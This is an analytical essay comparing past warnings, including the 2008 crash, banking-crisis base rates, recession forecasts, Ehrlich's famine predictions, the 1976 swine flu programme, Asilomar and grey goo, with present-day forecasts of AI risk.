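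Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve at the time, describes the crisis in Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007-09 crisis*. Mortgage defaults rose in early 2007 as house prices fell. In August the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it could not value the assets in three of its funds. Investors couldn't tell which securities contained bad mortgages, so they stopped lending against almost any kind of private debt. Firms that lost their funding had to sell assets, which pushed down prices and weakened other firms that held the same assets. The strain was worst after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008.

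Another investment bank, Bear Stearns, had nearly collapsed that March. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress set up to explain the crash, heard that Bear's assets were 38 times its tangible equity, so a fall of less than 3% in their value would have wiped out the owners' stake. Calculated Risk (2008), a finance blog, quotes a report that Bear's ready funds fell from $12.4 billion to $2 billion in one day. Christopher Cox, the head of the agency that supervised Bear, told lawmakers that the bank had been adequately capitalised throughout, but the capital test it had passed did not measure how quickly lenders could withdraw their money.

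Economists still disagree about how much the panic mattered. Bernanke finds that measures of the panic predict the steep fall in output and jobs, while measures of housing and of weakened balance sheets do not. He concedes that household debt may affect the economy too slowly for his method to detect. His finding also makes the Fed look good, because it spent heavily to stop the panic. Bruegel's *Financial panic and the Great Recession* reports that the economist Dean Baker objects to this account and mainly blames the collapse of the housing bubble. If Baker is right, 2008 is less useful as a warning about tightly connected systems, because the collapse would have caused most of the damage even without the panic.

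### What resembles AI

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed executives and officials who had ignored warnings. Some details of the crisis do resemble the situation with AI. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives contracts created. Supervisors thought the industry had spread its risks when it had concentrated them. But an auditor with enough time could have read the mortgage files. Nobody can yet read a large neural network that way, so the comparison probably understates how opaque AI is.

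Competition made the 2008 crash worse. Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, took on more risky loans to gain market share just as house prices were peaking. AI companies face a similar temptation to rush a release when a rival is about to publish.

Banks and credit-rating agencies also trusted mathematical models in place of judgment. According to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, testified that even $40 billion of mortgage securities would not have "excited my attention". Many of the models assumed that house prices would not fall steeply across the whole country at once, so they were wrong at the same time. If five banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that all five fail is about one in three million. If the 5% risk instead comes from an error in one model that all five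 depend on, the chance is one in 20. Shared reliance on the same models is the most useful part of the comparison with AI, because thousands of companies now build products on a handful of AI models and would share any flaw in them.

However, the Commission denied that the cause was "computer models gone haywire". It blamed people who had the power to stop dangerous lending and chose not to. A pessimist can cite 2008 to show how companies and regulators mishandle a risk, but it is a poor precedent for a machine escaping human control.

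The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also started from a crash and looked back for warning signs, which is selection on the dependent variable. Three of its members, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, objected in a joint dissent that countries with different rules had also suffered housing bubbles and bank failures.

### How common banking crises are

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 crises from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. An episode normally qualifies if the banking system shows serious distress, such as runs or large losses, and the government responds with at least three of six drastic measures. These include nationalising important banks, freezing deposits and spending at least 3% of GDP on rescues. If losses are very large, the episode qualifies even if the government takes fewer than three of these measures.

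That is about three crises a year. Across roughly 190 countries, it averages 1.5% per country per year, or one crisis per country every 65 years. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) uses a different list, covering 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and relying partly on crashes in bank shares. On that list, a crisis begins in 4% of country-years, or once every 25 years per country. By Laeven and Valencia's count, most countries have had at least one crisis, and Argentina has had four.

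A list of famous banking crises therefore misleads readers about the base rate less than a list of reactor accidents does, since severe core damage has happened about once in 4,000 reactor-years. The list of banking crises is still poor evidence of the rate, but the impression it leaves happens to be roughly correct.

The cost of the American crisis was fairly typical. Over four years the United States lost output worth 30% of a year's GDP, measured against its earlier trend, and the government spent 4.5% of GDP on repairing the financial system. The medians for high-income countries are about 32% and 6.7%. But 24 of the 164 crises began in 2007 or 2008, so those medians partly measure the same event. Laeven and Valencia also warn that the output figures include losses from other problems at the time.

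The 2008 crash was unusual in how many rich countries it hit at once. Worldwide crises of that kind are much rarer, with perhaps two in a century if one counts the 1930s. Pessimists who cite 2008 to show that banks fail together are therefore using an ordinary example, but it is an extreme one if they present it as a global breakdown. Optimists can add that about two-thirds of all the crises ended in less than five years.

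### Forecasters who see nothing and forecasters who see too much

Professional forecasters almost never predict recessions well in advance. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a period that included 153 recessions, meaning years in which output fell. In April of the year before, the average private forecast missed 148 of them and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147. In October of the recession year, private forecasters still missed 35 and the IMF 40. According to a separate count by an economist named Brigden, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the IMF has not predicted any recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead since 1988.

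They also seldom raised false alarms. In 1,153 country-years without a recession, the average private forecast from the previous April wrongly predicted a recession eight times, and the IMF's forecast did so 14 times.

An and colleagues consider whether forecasters missed recessions because they lacked information or because they had little reason to speak up, since a wrong alarm may hurt them more than a correct one helps. They lean towards lack of information, because forecasters missed strong booms too. The way economists report forecasts probably also contributes to the misses. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that output will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her average forecast is growth of 1.5%, so if the recession comes she will have "missed" it, even though she gave it a 30% chance. As with Fermi's ten percent, one would need to know the probability to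 judge her.

That excuse is only partly valid. In October 2008, at the height of the panic, the Fed's staff expected unemployment to peak a little above 7%, but it reached 10% a year later.

People who predict a crash every year make the opposite mistake. The usual joke about them is the economist Paul Samuelson's line that Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions. *stock market saying?* (O'Toole 2017) traces it to Newsweek of 19 September 1966. Samuelson aimed it at the stock market, not at gloomy forecasters. *Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions* (Popik) shows that commentators had boasted that market falls predicted four of the last five recessions, and Samuelson called this an understatement. Taken literally, nine warnings for five recessions would be an excellent record. By contrast, someone who had predicted a recession every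 year in all the countries that An and colleagues studied would have caught all 153 recessions and been wrong 1,153 times.

### A signal that is right a third of the time

Greenwood and colleagues looked for a signal that would warn of crises without constant false alarms. They put a country in the "red zone" when three-year growth in credit to businesses or households was in the top fifth of their sample and growth in share or house prices was in the top third. A crisis followed within three years about 40% of the time, compared with 7% in normal times. A looser "yellow zone" lowers both thresholds. The table lists these signals alongside the recession forecasts, though predicting a banking crisis within three years is different from predicting a recession next year.

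| Source of warning | Warnings | Proved right | Events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasters, April of the year before | 13 | 5 (38%) | 5 of 153 recessions |
| IMF, April of the year before | 20 | 6 (30%) | 6 of 153 recessions |
| Predicting a recession every year | 1,306 | 153 (12%) | 153 of 153 recessions |
| Red zone for businesses and households together | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 crises |
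| Red zone for either | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 crises |
| Yellow zone for either | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 crises |

The forecasters gave very few warnings, but those warnings were right about as often as the red zone's. A stricter signal is more reliable but misses most crises, while a looser one catches most crises, but most of its warnings are false alarms. No setting avoids both errors, so a critic can always find false alarms in the record of a useful warning system.

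The numbers have some weaknesses. Red-zone years tend to come in runs, so the 61 correct signals point to only 32 crises. The thresholds also draw on data from the whole period, including years that were still in the future when a signal appeared. But Greenwood and colleagues got similar results when they set the thresholds using only past data, and when they ended the sample before 2008.

The United States shows how hard it can be to judge whether a warning was false. Its households were in the red zone from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis began in 2007. Under the three-year rule, the signals of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms. Someone who warned of a crisis in 2002 would have seemed wrong for five years and then prescient.

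Whether to act on a signal like this depends on the costs of missing a crisis and of responding to a false alarm. Greenwood and colleagues put the cost of a crisis at 1.5 times a year's output, because most studies find that the lost output never fully comes back. They suppose that a forceful response, such as making banks hold much more capital, would make a coming crisis 30% less severe, saving 45% of a year's output. If no crisis was coming, they suppose the same response would cost 1% of output for two years, or 2% in all.

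On those assumptions, acting on every red-zone signal in their sample would have saved 32 × 45%, or about 14 years' worth of a country's output. The 109 false alarms would have wasted 109 × 2%, or about two years' worth. Greenwood and colleagues calculate that doing nothing makes sense only if acting would reduce a crisis's severity by about 2% or less.

They admit that they have no rigorous estimates of what such measures achieve, so the 30% is an assumption. They also offer some evidence that acting on a false alarm does little harm, since economies grew at about their normal pace after a red-zone signal that no crisis followed. This evidence is limited, because it shows that those booms did little harm, but not how much harm it would have done to cut them short.

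The reasoning applies to AI better than the numbers do. A warning can be worth heeding even if most warnings of its kind prove wrong, so a list of failed predictions does not settle whether to act on the next one. But the 40% comes from 50 crises, and there is no comparable series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. An optimist can also accept the argument and reply that slowing AI would cost far more than 2% of a year's output.

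### Shocks that stayed small

Some financial shocks did not become crises. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 22%. The Federal Reserve promised to keep banks and brokers supplied with cash, and no recession followed until 1990. The Fed supplied the cash mainly by buying bonds and encouraging banks to lend, so there was no large rescue to pay for.

In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to failing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns* (2008), Fed officials helped persuade a group of American and European firms to put in several billion dollars. These private investors paid for the rescue and received a majority share in return. However, after any rescue, lenders may take more risks if they expect another one.

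It can take a while to learn whether a financial shock has been contained. In March 2008 JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns with more than $29 billion in government assistance, and for six months the rescue could have looked like another success.

In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The bank failed, as did Signature Bank that month and First Republic in May. The government protected all depositors at the first two, including those above the insurance limit, and the Fed offered other banks loans on easy terms. According to its page on the charge, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $19.2 billion as of March 2024. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) lowers the estimate to $16.7 billion and explains that large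 banks are paying it. That estimate included $1.71 billion that the former parent of Silicon Valley Bank was claiming in court. According to *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors* (Williams, 2026), a judge ruled in August that the FDIC may keep the money, which could reduce the cost to about $15 billion. Even $16.7 billion is only about 0.06% of American GDP, compared with the 4.5% that the government spent after 2007.

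Switzerland took a larger risk with Credit Suisse, which held 14% of the country's banking assets. The central bank lent 168 billion francs, around a fifth of Swiss GDP, and the state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses to get UBS to take over the bank. The state spent nothing on restructuring. Laeven and Valencia count neither the Swiss nor the American failures of 2023 as systemic crises. The Swiss loans reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under the 5% threshold for emergency lending to count as one of their six drastic measures. A count of crises therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous moments because governments handled them quickly.

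The Covid pandemic is a larger example. Many people feared that it would set off a wave of banking crises, but none came. Laeven and Valencia credit both the stricter capital rules that governments adopted after 2008 and unprecedented public support for the economy. That makes it a quiet success rather than a false alarm, but it is hard to tell how well the rules would have worked without so much public support.

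## Famine, swine flu and recombinant DNA: disasters that were feared and did not come

It is hard to say whether Y2K was a false alarm or a disaster that preparation prevented. Historians and scientists have provided much better evidence about three other feared disasters: the famines that Paul Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s, the swine flu pandemic that American officials prepared for in 1976, and the epidemics that biologists feared from recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms.

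### The famines forecast for the 1970s

Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. It was published in 1968 under his name alone and sold millions of copies. The book predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. In 1970 Ehrlich told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years, by which he meant that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

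Ehrlich's forecast was extreme even by the standards of the time. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, including about 30 million in China around 1960. Ehrlich was predicting that famine would kill more people in one decade than it had in the previous century.

The economist Stephen Devereux, cited in Smithsonian magazine, put deaths from starvation in the 1970s at four to five million. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Ehrlich's figure was at least 40 times Devereux's estimate. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) gives a lower total, about 3.3 million, for six famines that took place mainly in that decade. The world's death rate fell over the same period.

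| Famine | Deaths | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sahel, 1969–74 | 101,000 | Drought, economic marginalisation |
| Ethiopia, 1973–74 | 200,000 | Drought, feudalism, failed relief |
| Bangladesh, 1974 | 1,500,000 | Floods, aftermath of civil war, loss of American food aid |
| Henan, China, 1975 | 230,000 | Floods, failed relief |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1,210,000 | Khmer Rouge collectivisation, enforced starvation and extermination |
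| East Timor, 1975–79 | 103,000 | Indonesian counterinsurgency |

Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) reports that the food available per person did not fall during the famine in Bangladesh, although that famine, in a poor and crowded country, looks most like the disaster Ehrlich had in mind. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay. In Cambodia and East Timor, governments and armies caused most of the deaths.

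Between 1961 and 2023 the world's cereal harvest grew by 250% and its population by 164%, according to Our World in Data's *Global cereal production has grown much faster than population*. That is about a third more grain per person. Most of the increase came from higher yields. In 2024 the average yield was 4.2 tonnes per hectare worldwide and 1.7 in Africa, according to Our World in Data's *Cereal yields have increased in all regions, but Africa lags behind*. About one person in four was hungry when the book appeared. In 2025 the share was 7.8%, or roughly 645 million people, UN News (2026) reported.

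Famine has not ended. The World Peace Foundation counts fewer than nine million famine deaths from 1970 to 2022, or about 170,000 a year, compared with 1.3 million a year in the previous century. It warns that the toll has risen again in recent years. War and abuses of power cause most of these deaths, so they are poor evidence for Ehrlich's theory that population growth would outrun the food supply.

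It is harder to say whether hunger on a huge scale would have come without countermeasures. The monsoon failed in India in 1965 and 1966, and the country depended on shipments of American wheat. In 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed for short, high-yielding wheat that Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico. The 1968 harvest beat the previous record by about a third. Borlaug worried about population growth, and when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 he said that the new crops had only bought time. If new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation count as countermeasures, then countermeasures quietly succeeded in India.

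Ehrlich's forecast, as he stated it, was still a false alarm. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve whatever crash programmes governments began, yet Indian farmers were already planting the seeds when his book came out. Because he said that nothing could stop the famine, he cannot take credit for its being averted.

Ehrlich preferred to call the stories of famine and collapse in *The Population Bomb* "scenarios". The book tells readers that they are possibilities rather than predictions, but Smithsonian magazine points out that he slipped into plain prediction there and did so more often elsewhere. After he died in March 2026, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a tribute that November that gave the book one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that a scientific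 journal should deal seriously with forecasts that proved false. She is right, and the tribute is a good example of admirers leaving a false alarm out of the record.

### What the fear of overpopulation helped to justify

Pessimists Archive blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. According to Smithsonian magazine, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for water, electricity, ration cards and medical care, and Chinese officials coerced women into possibly 100 million abortions. The magazine dates more than eight million Indian sterilisations to 1975 alone, but Demsas dates them to 1976 and 1977. Her dates fit better with the Emergency, which began in June 1975 and during which Indira Gandhi ruled without normal parliamentary democracy.

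Judging by the dates, Ehrlich played a smaller part than Pessimists Archive suggests. India adopted family planning as official policy in 1952, when he was a student. *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* describes how the government built up numerical targets and cash incentives over the next two decades, and treats the Emergency as the culmination of that approach. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, which draws on the records of the official inquiry into the Emergency, argues that the government intended sterilisation as a technical cure for poverty.

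Mao Zedong was calling for planned births in China by 1957. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) shows that coercion became national policy soon after 1970, a decade before the one-child policy. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those who became pregnant without permission until they agreed to abortions. As much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began.

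The one-child limit owed a good deal to Western alarm. Greenhalgh (2003) traces its core ideas to the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to explore how growth might end in collapse. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, adapted the Club's work for China between 1978 and 1980. Law & Liberty says Song also took material from *The Population Bomb*, although Song himself named a British manifesto instead.

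So Ehrlich was one prominent advocate in a movement older than his book, but he still bears some responsibility for what he recommended. He wanted the Indian government to sterilise men who already had three children, and Demsas notes that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments. Smithsonian magazine says in his defence that he did not advocate the programmes' brutality, but it is hard to see how anyone could have sterilised millions of unwilling men without it.

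### Ehrlich beside Yudkowsky

Pessimists Archive opens its comparison with Ehrlich's prediction that the end would come within 15 years, and suggests that a reader in 2023 might have taken it for Yudkowsky's. It also quotes Yudkowsky's view that a child conceived in 2022 had no more than "a fair chance" of surviving until kindergarten. The two men do sound alike, but Ehrlich is a single forecaster, chosen because he was wrong. Comparing Yudkowsky with Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who correctly warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, would prove just as little about AI.

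Pessimists Archive takes a more useful question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before a prophet admits that his reasoning was wrong. Events could refute Ehrlich because he named dates. Ben Landau-Taylor observes in Palladium that Yudkowsky deliberately names no dates for superhuman AI. Yudkowsky may be honestly uncertain, but without dates the passing years are little evidence against him. Even his kindergarten remark would not be refuted if every one of those children started school in 2027 or 2028, because he said only that there was "a fair chance".

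Pessimists Archive also makes arguments about AI itself. Yudkowsky compares fighting a superhuman AI to playing against a strong chess program. The newsletter replies that chess is a poor model because a computer can practise by playing itself millions of times, while nobody can simulate the real world that well. Such an argument can be tested against what AI systems do. The newsletter's aside that nobody was close to building superhuman AI has become less plausible since 2023.

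It also warns that alarm about AI will cause deaths by delaying new drugs. Ehrlich is a fair precedent here, because the harm a false alarm does depends on the remedy people adopt. The open letter of 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which is far milder than compulsory sterilisation. Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike is more extreme than a pause.

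### Testing Landau-Taylor's list

Landau-Taylor covers a century of such fears, starting after the First World War. He describes a pattern in which intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, without good grounds for the timing. When it has not happened after twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest. Ehrlich went wrong in moving from "possible" to "soon", and it is reasonable to check forecasts about AI for the same error.

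The list is weaker evidence than the pattern, because Landau-Taylor counts a prediction as failed if civilisation survived. By that test every past prediction must have failed, since nobody could have published the list if civilisation had collapsed. The list therefore excludes true warnings, just as a list of disasters excludes cases that went well. The record is more mixed if a prediction can count as correct without civilisation collapsing.

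| Fear | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Air raids wipe out civilisation | Bombers destroyed many cities, but civilisation survived | True warning, exaggerated |
| Nuclear war | None since 1945 | Undecided |
| Mass famine from overpopulation | Harvests outgrew population | False alarm, as Ehrlich put it |
| Metals and fuels run out | Supplies grew | False alarm so far |
| Smog and acid rain | Rules cut emissions in rich countries | Real harm, later reduced |
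| CFCs | Governments phased them out | Success |
| Global warming makes Earth uninhabitable | Warming continues, far short of that | Undecided |

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air power. The Second World War began seven years later. Landau-Taylor argues that Baldwin exaggerated, because the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Baldwin did exaggerate, but ignoring his warning altogether would have been a worse mistake.

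Landau-Taylor credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving pollution, but says in the same passage that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements. The second explanation is closer to the truth. A smog in London in December 1952 killed at least 4,000 people, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. American power stations cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, by more than 90% after Congress capped them in 1990. In both cases, ordinary competition had not given companies enough reason to clean up.

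The evidence on CFCs is stronger because scientists have estimated what would have happened without regulation. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated that world, and in the simulation about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This is a model's projection, but the ozone hole was real, and it stopped growing after governments acted.

The fear of running out of raw materials is a better example for Landau-Taylor. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next decade. After adjustment for inflation, all five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Optimists love this story, but it too is a selected case. Although Simon was right that the world was not running out of raw materials, economists who later checked every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won the bet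 in most of them.

Recognizing that smog and CFCs were not false alarms does not make them evidence for the pessimists, because they fit the view of the many AI risk optimists who expect regulation to deal with the danger. They are awkward for an optimist who cites failed prophecies as a reason to leave AI alone.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the cases, including his. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which the new health secretary commissioned after the vaccination programme ended, explains why this worried officials. The virus seemed to be passing between people, which nobody had seen on this scale since the 1920s. Hardly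 anyone under 50 would have antibodies. And experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which by the estimates of the time killed 20 million people, half a million of them Americans.

Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, but only 13 fell ill and only the hiker died. Investigators searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and other countries, and found no human outbreak. By March the virus had apparently vanished from Fort Dix.

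Officials had milder precedents. Flu viruses had changed sharply in 1957 and 1968, and the pandemics that followed were far less deadly than the one in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg also mention that swine flu was thought to be the chief cause of human flu for about a decade after the First World War, and for most of that time it was much less severe than in its first great wave. Many of the victims in 1918 had died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could by then treat with antibiotics.

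David Mathews, then health secretary, gave the White House budget office a figure of a million deaths. Scaling the American flu deaths of 1918 up to the population of 1976 also gives about a million. Doing the same with later CDC estimates for the 1957 and 1968 pandemics gives roughly 150,000 and 110,000.

Officials vividly remembered the 1957 and 1968 pandemics because vaccine had reached Americans too late both times. Since 1971, the responsible agencies had been holding workshops on how to do better. Officials took the size of the danger from 1918 and the need for speed from 1957 and 1968. Each lesson was reasonable on its own, but together they supported vaccinating everyone at once and left out the main reason for caution, which was that recent pandemics had been fairly mild.

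Experts had also persuaded themselves that another pandemic was due. The morning after CDC identified the virus, the New York Times ran an article by Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, who wrote that pandemics had come exactly eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Those dates give only two intervals, and Neustadt and Fineberg call the evidence for such cycles "rather scanty".

The press reinforced the comparison with the 1918 flu. NBC illustrated its report on the outbreak with old photographs of people in masks. CDC staff later complained that journalists had harped on 1918, but the agency had brought up the comparison in its own briefing, and Neustadt and Fineberg doubt that the story would have been news without it.

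Members of the committee that advised CDC on vaccines privately put the chance of a swine flu pandemic at 2% to 20%, but nobody asked for these estimates and passed them on to President Ford. One member, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Ford instead announced in March that the government would vaccinate every American.

Injections began in October. Neustadt and Fineberg report that more than 40 million people received one before the government stopped the programme on 16 December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Investigators found 532 cases among recently vaccinated people. Some would have fallen ill anyway, and the usual estimate is that the vaccine caused slightly less than one case per 100,000 injections, or about 400 in all. About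 one patient in twenty dies of the syndrome, so the vaccine probably killed around 20 people.

The swine flu scare is the clearest false alarm of the three. The virus had disappeared seven months before anyone was vaccinated, so the vaccine cannot have stopped it.

Preparing for swine flu may still have been sensible. Suppose a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1957 had come, that it would have killed 116,000 Americans without a vaccine, and that the vaccine protected 70% of those who had it. Vaccinating 40 million people, nearly a fifth of the country, would have saved about 15,000 lives. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the committee's lowest estimate, the expected saving was 300 lives, far more than the 20 lost to vaccination. Counting only deaths, vaccination stops being worthwhile when the chance of a pandemic falls below about one in 750.

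By October the chance may well have been that low, because the winter flu season in the southern hemisphere had passed without an outbreak. The mistake was to decide in March both to make the vaccine and to inject it, with no set point for reviewing the evidence. The programme also damaged trust in public health officials, which the calculation leaves out. Stopping the programme held up ordinary flu vaccine as well. Neustadt and Fineberg's study opens with the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, recalling that he had to decide in February 1977 whether to release the withheld stocks.

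In May 1977 a different flu virus appeared in China and soon spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains that had circulated around 1950, and most virologists think it came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial. The pandemic was mild, but it is evidence that laboratories could start epidemics, a possibility biologists had been arguing about for several years.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

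In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the genes into people, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off from giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and from joining DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows scientists kept to it.

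About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought the restrictions unnecessary. The meeting agreed that most work should resume under safeguards matched to the likely danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed rules in June 1976.

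The rules combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary tidy laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain that could not survive bile salts and needed nutrients missing from the human gut. An accident could then cause an epidemic only if both barriers failed. If each barrier failed independently once in 1,000 accidents, both would fail in about one accident in a million.

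Evidence soon accumulated that the danger was small. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut infections concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that almost everyone used, could not easily be made to cause an epidemic. Laboratories had grown it since the 1920s, and it now colonised the human gut poorly. Researchers at NIH then tried to cause the feared accident by putting the genome of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the genome infected none of the mice.

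NIH began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA research in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. This was a rough test of whether the rules had been preventing disasters. If they had, accidents should have followed as the rules were relaxed and the number of laboratories multiplied, but there was no epidemic. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had carried out countless such experiments without a known hazard to public health.

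The absence of an epidemic is limited evidence that recombinant DNA research is safe. If a million experiments cause no epidemic, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, at 95% confidence. That rate would be reassuring for an ordinary accident but might not be for a pandemic. The record also consists mostly of harmless experiments, because NIH relaxed the rules for those first and kept stricter ones for dangerous microbes. It therefore provides little evidence about the work that Berg's letter singled out.

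Later events suggest that a small part of the fear was justified. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that adding an immune-system gene to mousepox had accidentally produced a virus that killed many vaccinated mice. Work with older techniques also caused human deaths. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

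Watson was right that the warning was a false alarm for ordinary gene splicing in E. coli K-12. But work that alters dangerous viruses poses a real hazard, which the containment rules may have kept small. Anyone who cites Asilomar as proof that scientists panic, or that their caution saved the world, leaves out one of these cases.

Asilomar also shows that responding to a false alarm need not disrupt research much. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered a narrow range of work, and NIH kept revising the rules as evidence came in. The rules did cause some delays. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a P4 laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene. A rival group at Genentech avoided the restriction by building the gene from chemicals, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982.

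Advocates of an AI pause can fairly cite Asilomar as a precedent for stopping briefly to look for evidence. But biologists in 1975 knew what evidence they needed and could get much of it within a few years by feeding bacteria to mice. An AI pause would need a comparable test and agreement beforehand on which results would end the pause.

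## Earlier warnings about AI and nanotechnology

Ehrlich's failures are weak evidence about AI risk pessimists, who have a forecasting record of their own. Their oldest forecasts concern nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with machines too small to see.

### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea of nanotechnology to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that if nanoscale machines could copy themselves, tough ones that escaped might spread "like blowing pollen" and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. People called this scenario "grey goo".

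*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), estimates how fast self-copying machines could consume the living world. Freitas thinks the simplest machine able to eat living matter would need about 70 million atoms and 100 seconds to copy itself. The living world contains enough carbon for about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of these machines. Starting from a single machine, the population would reach that mass after 109 doublings, or about three hours.

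Real machines would be much slower. If the wind carried them from a single release site, they would take at least 23 days to cover the planet. Heat is a tighter limit, because releasing the machines at many sites would not avoid it. Goo slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take 20 months, and faster goo would be hotter and easier to notice. Freitas concluded that, for every version he examined, people who kept watch could detect the goo early enough to fight it.

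Drexler (2004), who had earlier raised the alarm about grey goo, called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He argued that a desktop factory that could not copy itself would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering that goo would require. He still held that physics allows runaway copying, but he thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with nanotechnology. He regretted the catchy name because he believed the fear had hindered research and honest discussion.

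Nobody has built the machines that could cause grey goo, so forty years without it are almost no evidence that such machines would be safe. Drexler's later engineering argument is a better reason to discount the fear, and it would have been just as good in 1986.

### Yudkowsky's first deadline

In *The Plan to Singularity*, written when he was about 20, Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He thought a war fought with nanoweapons was far more likely than grey goo, and he expected such weapons to destroy the world unless someone changed its course.

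Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, and then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. It didn't arrive in that period. A forecaster who had given it a 10% chance of arriving in those years would have assigned 90% to the actual outcome, 18 times the 5% that Yudkowsky assigned.

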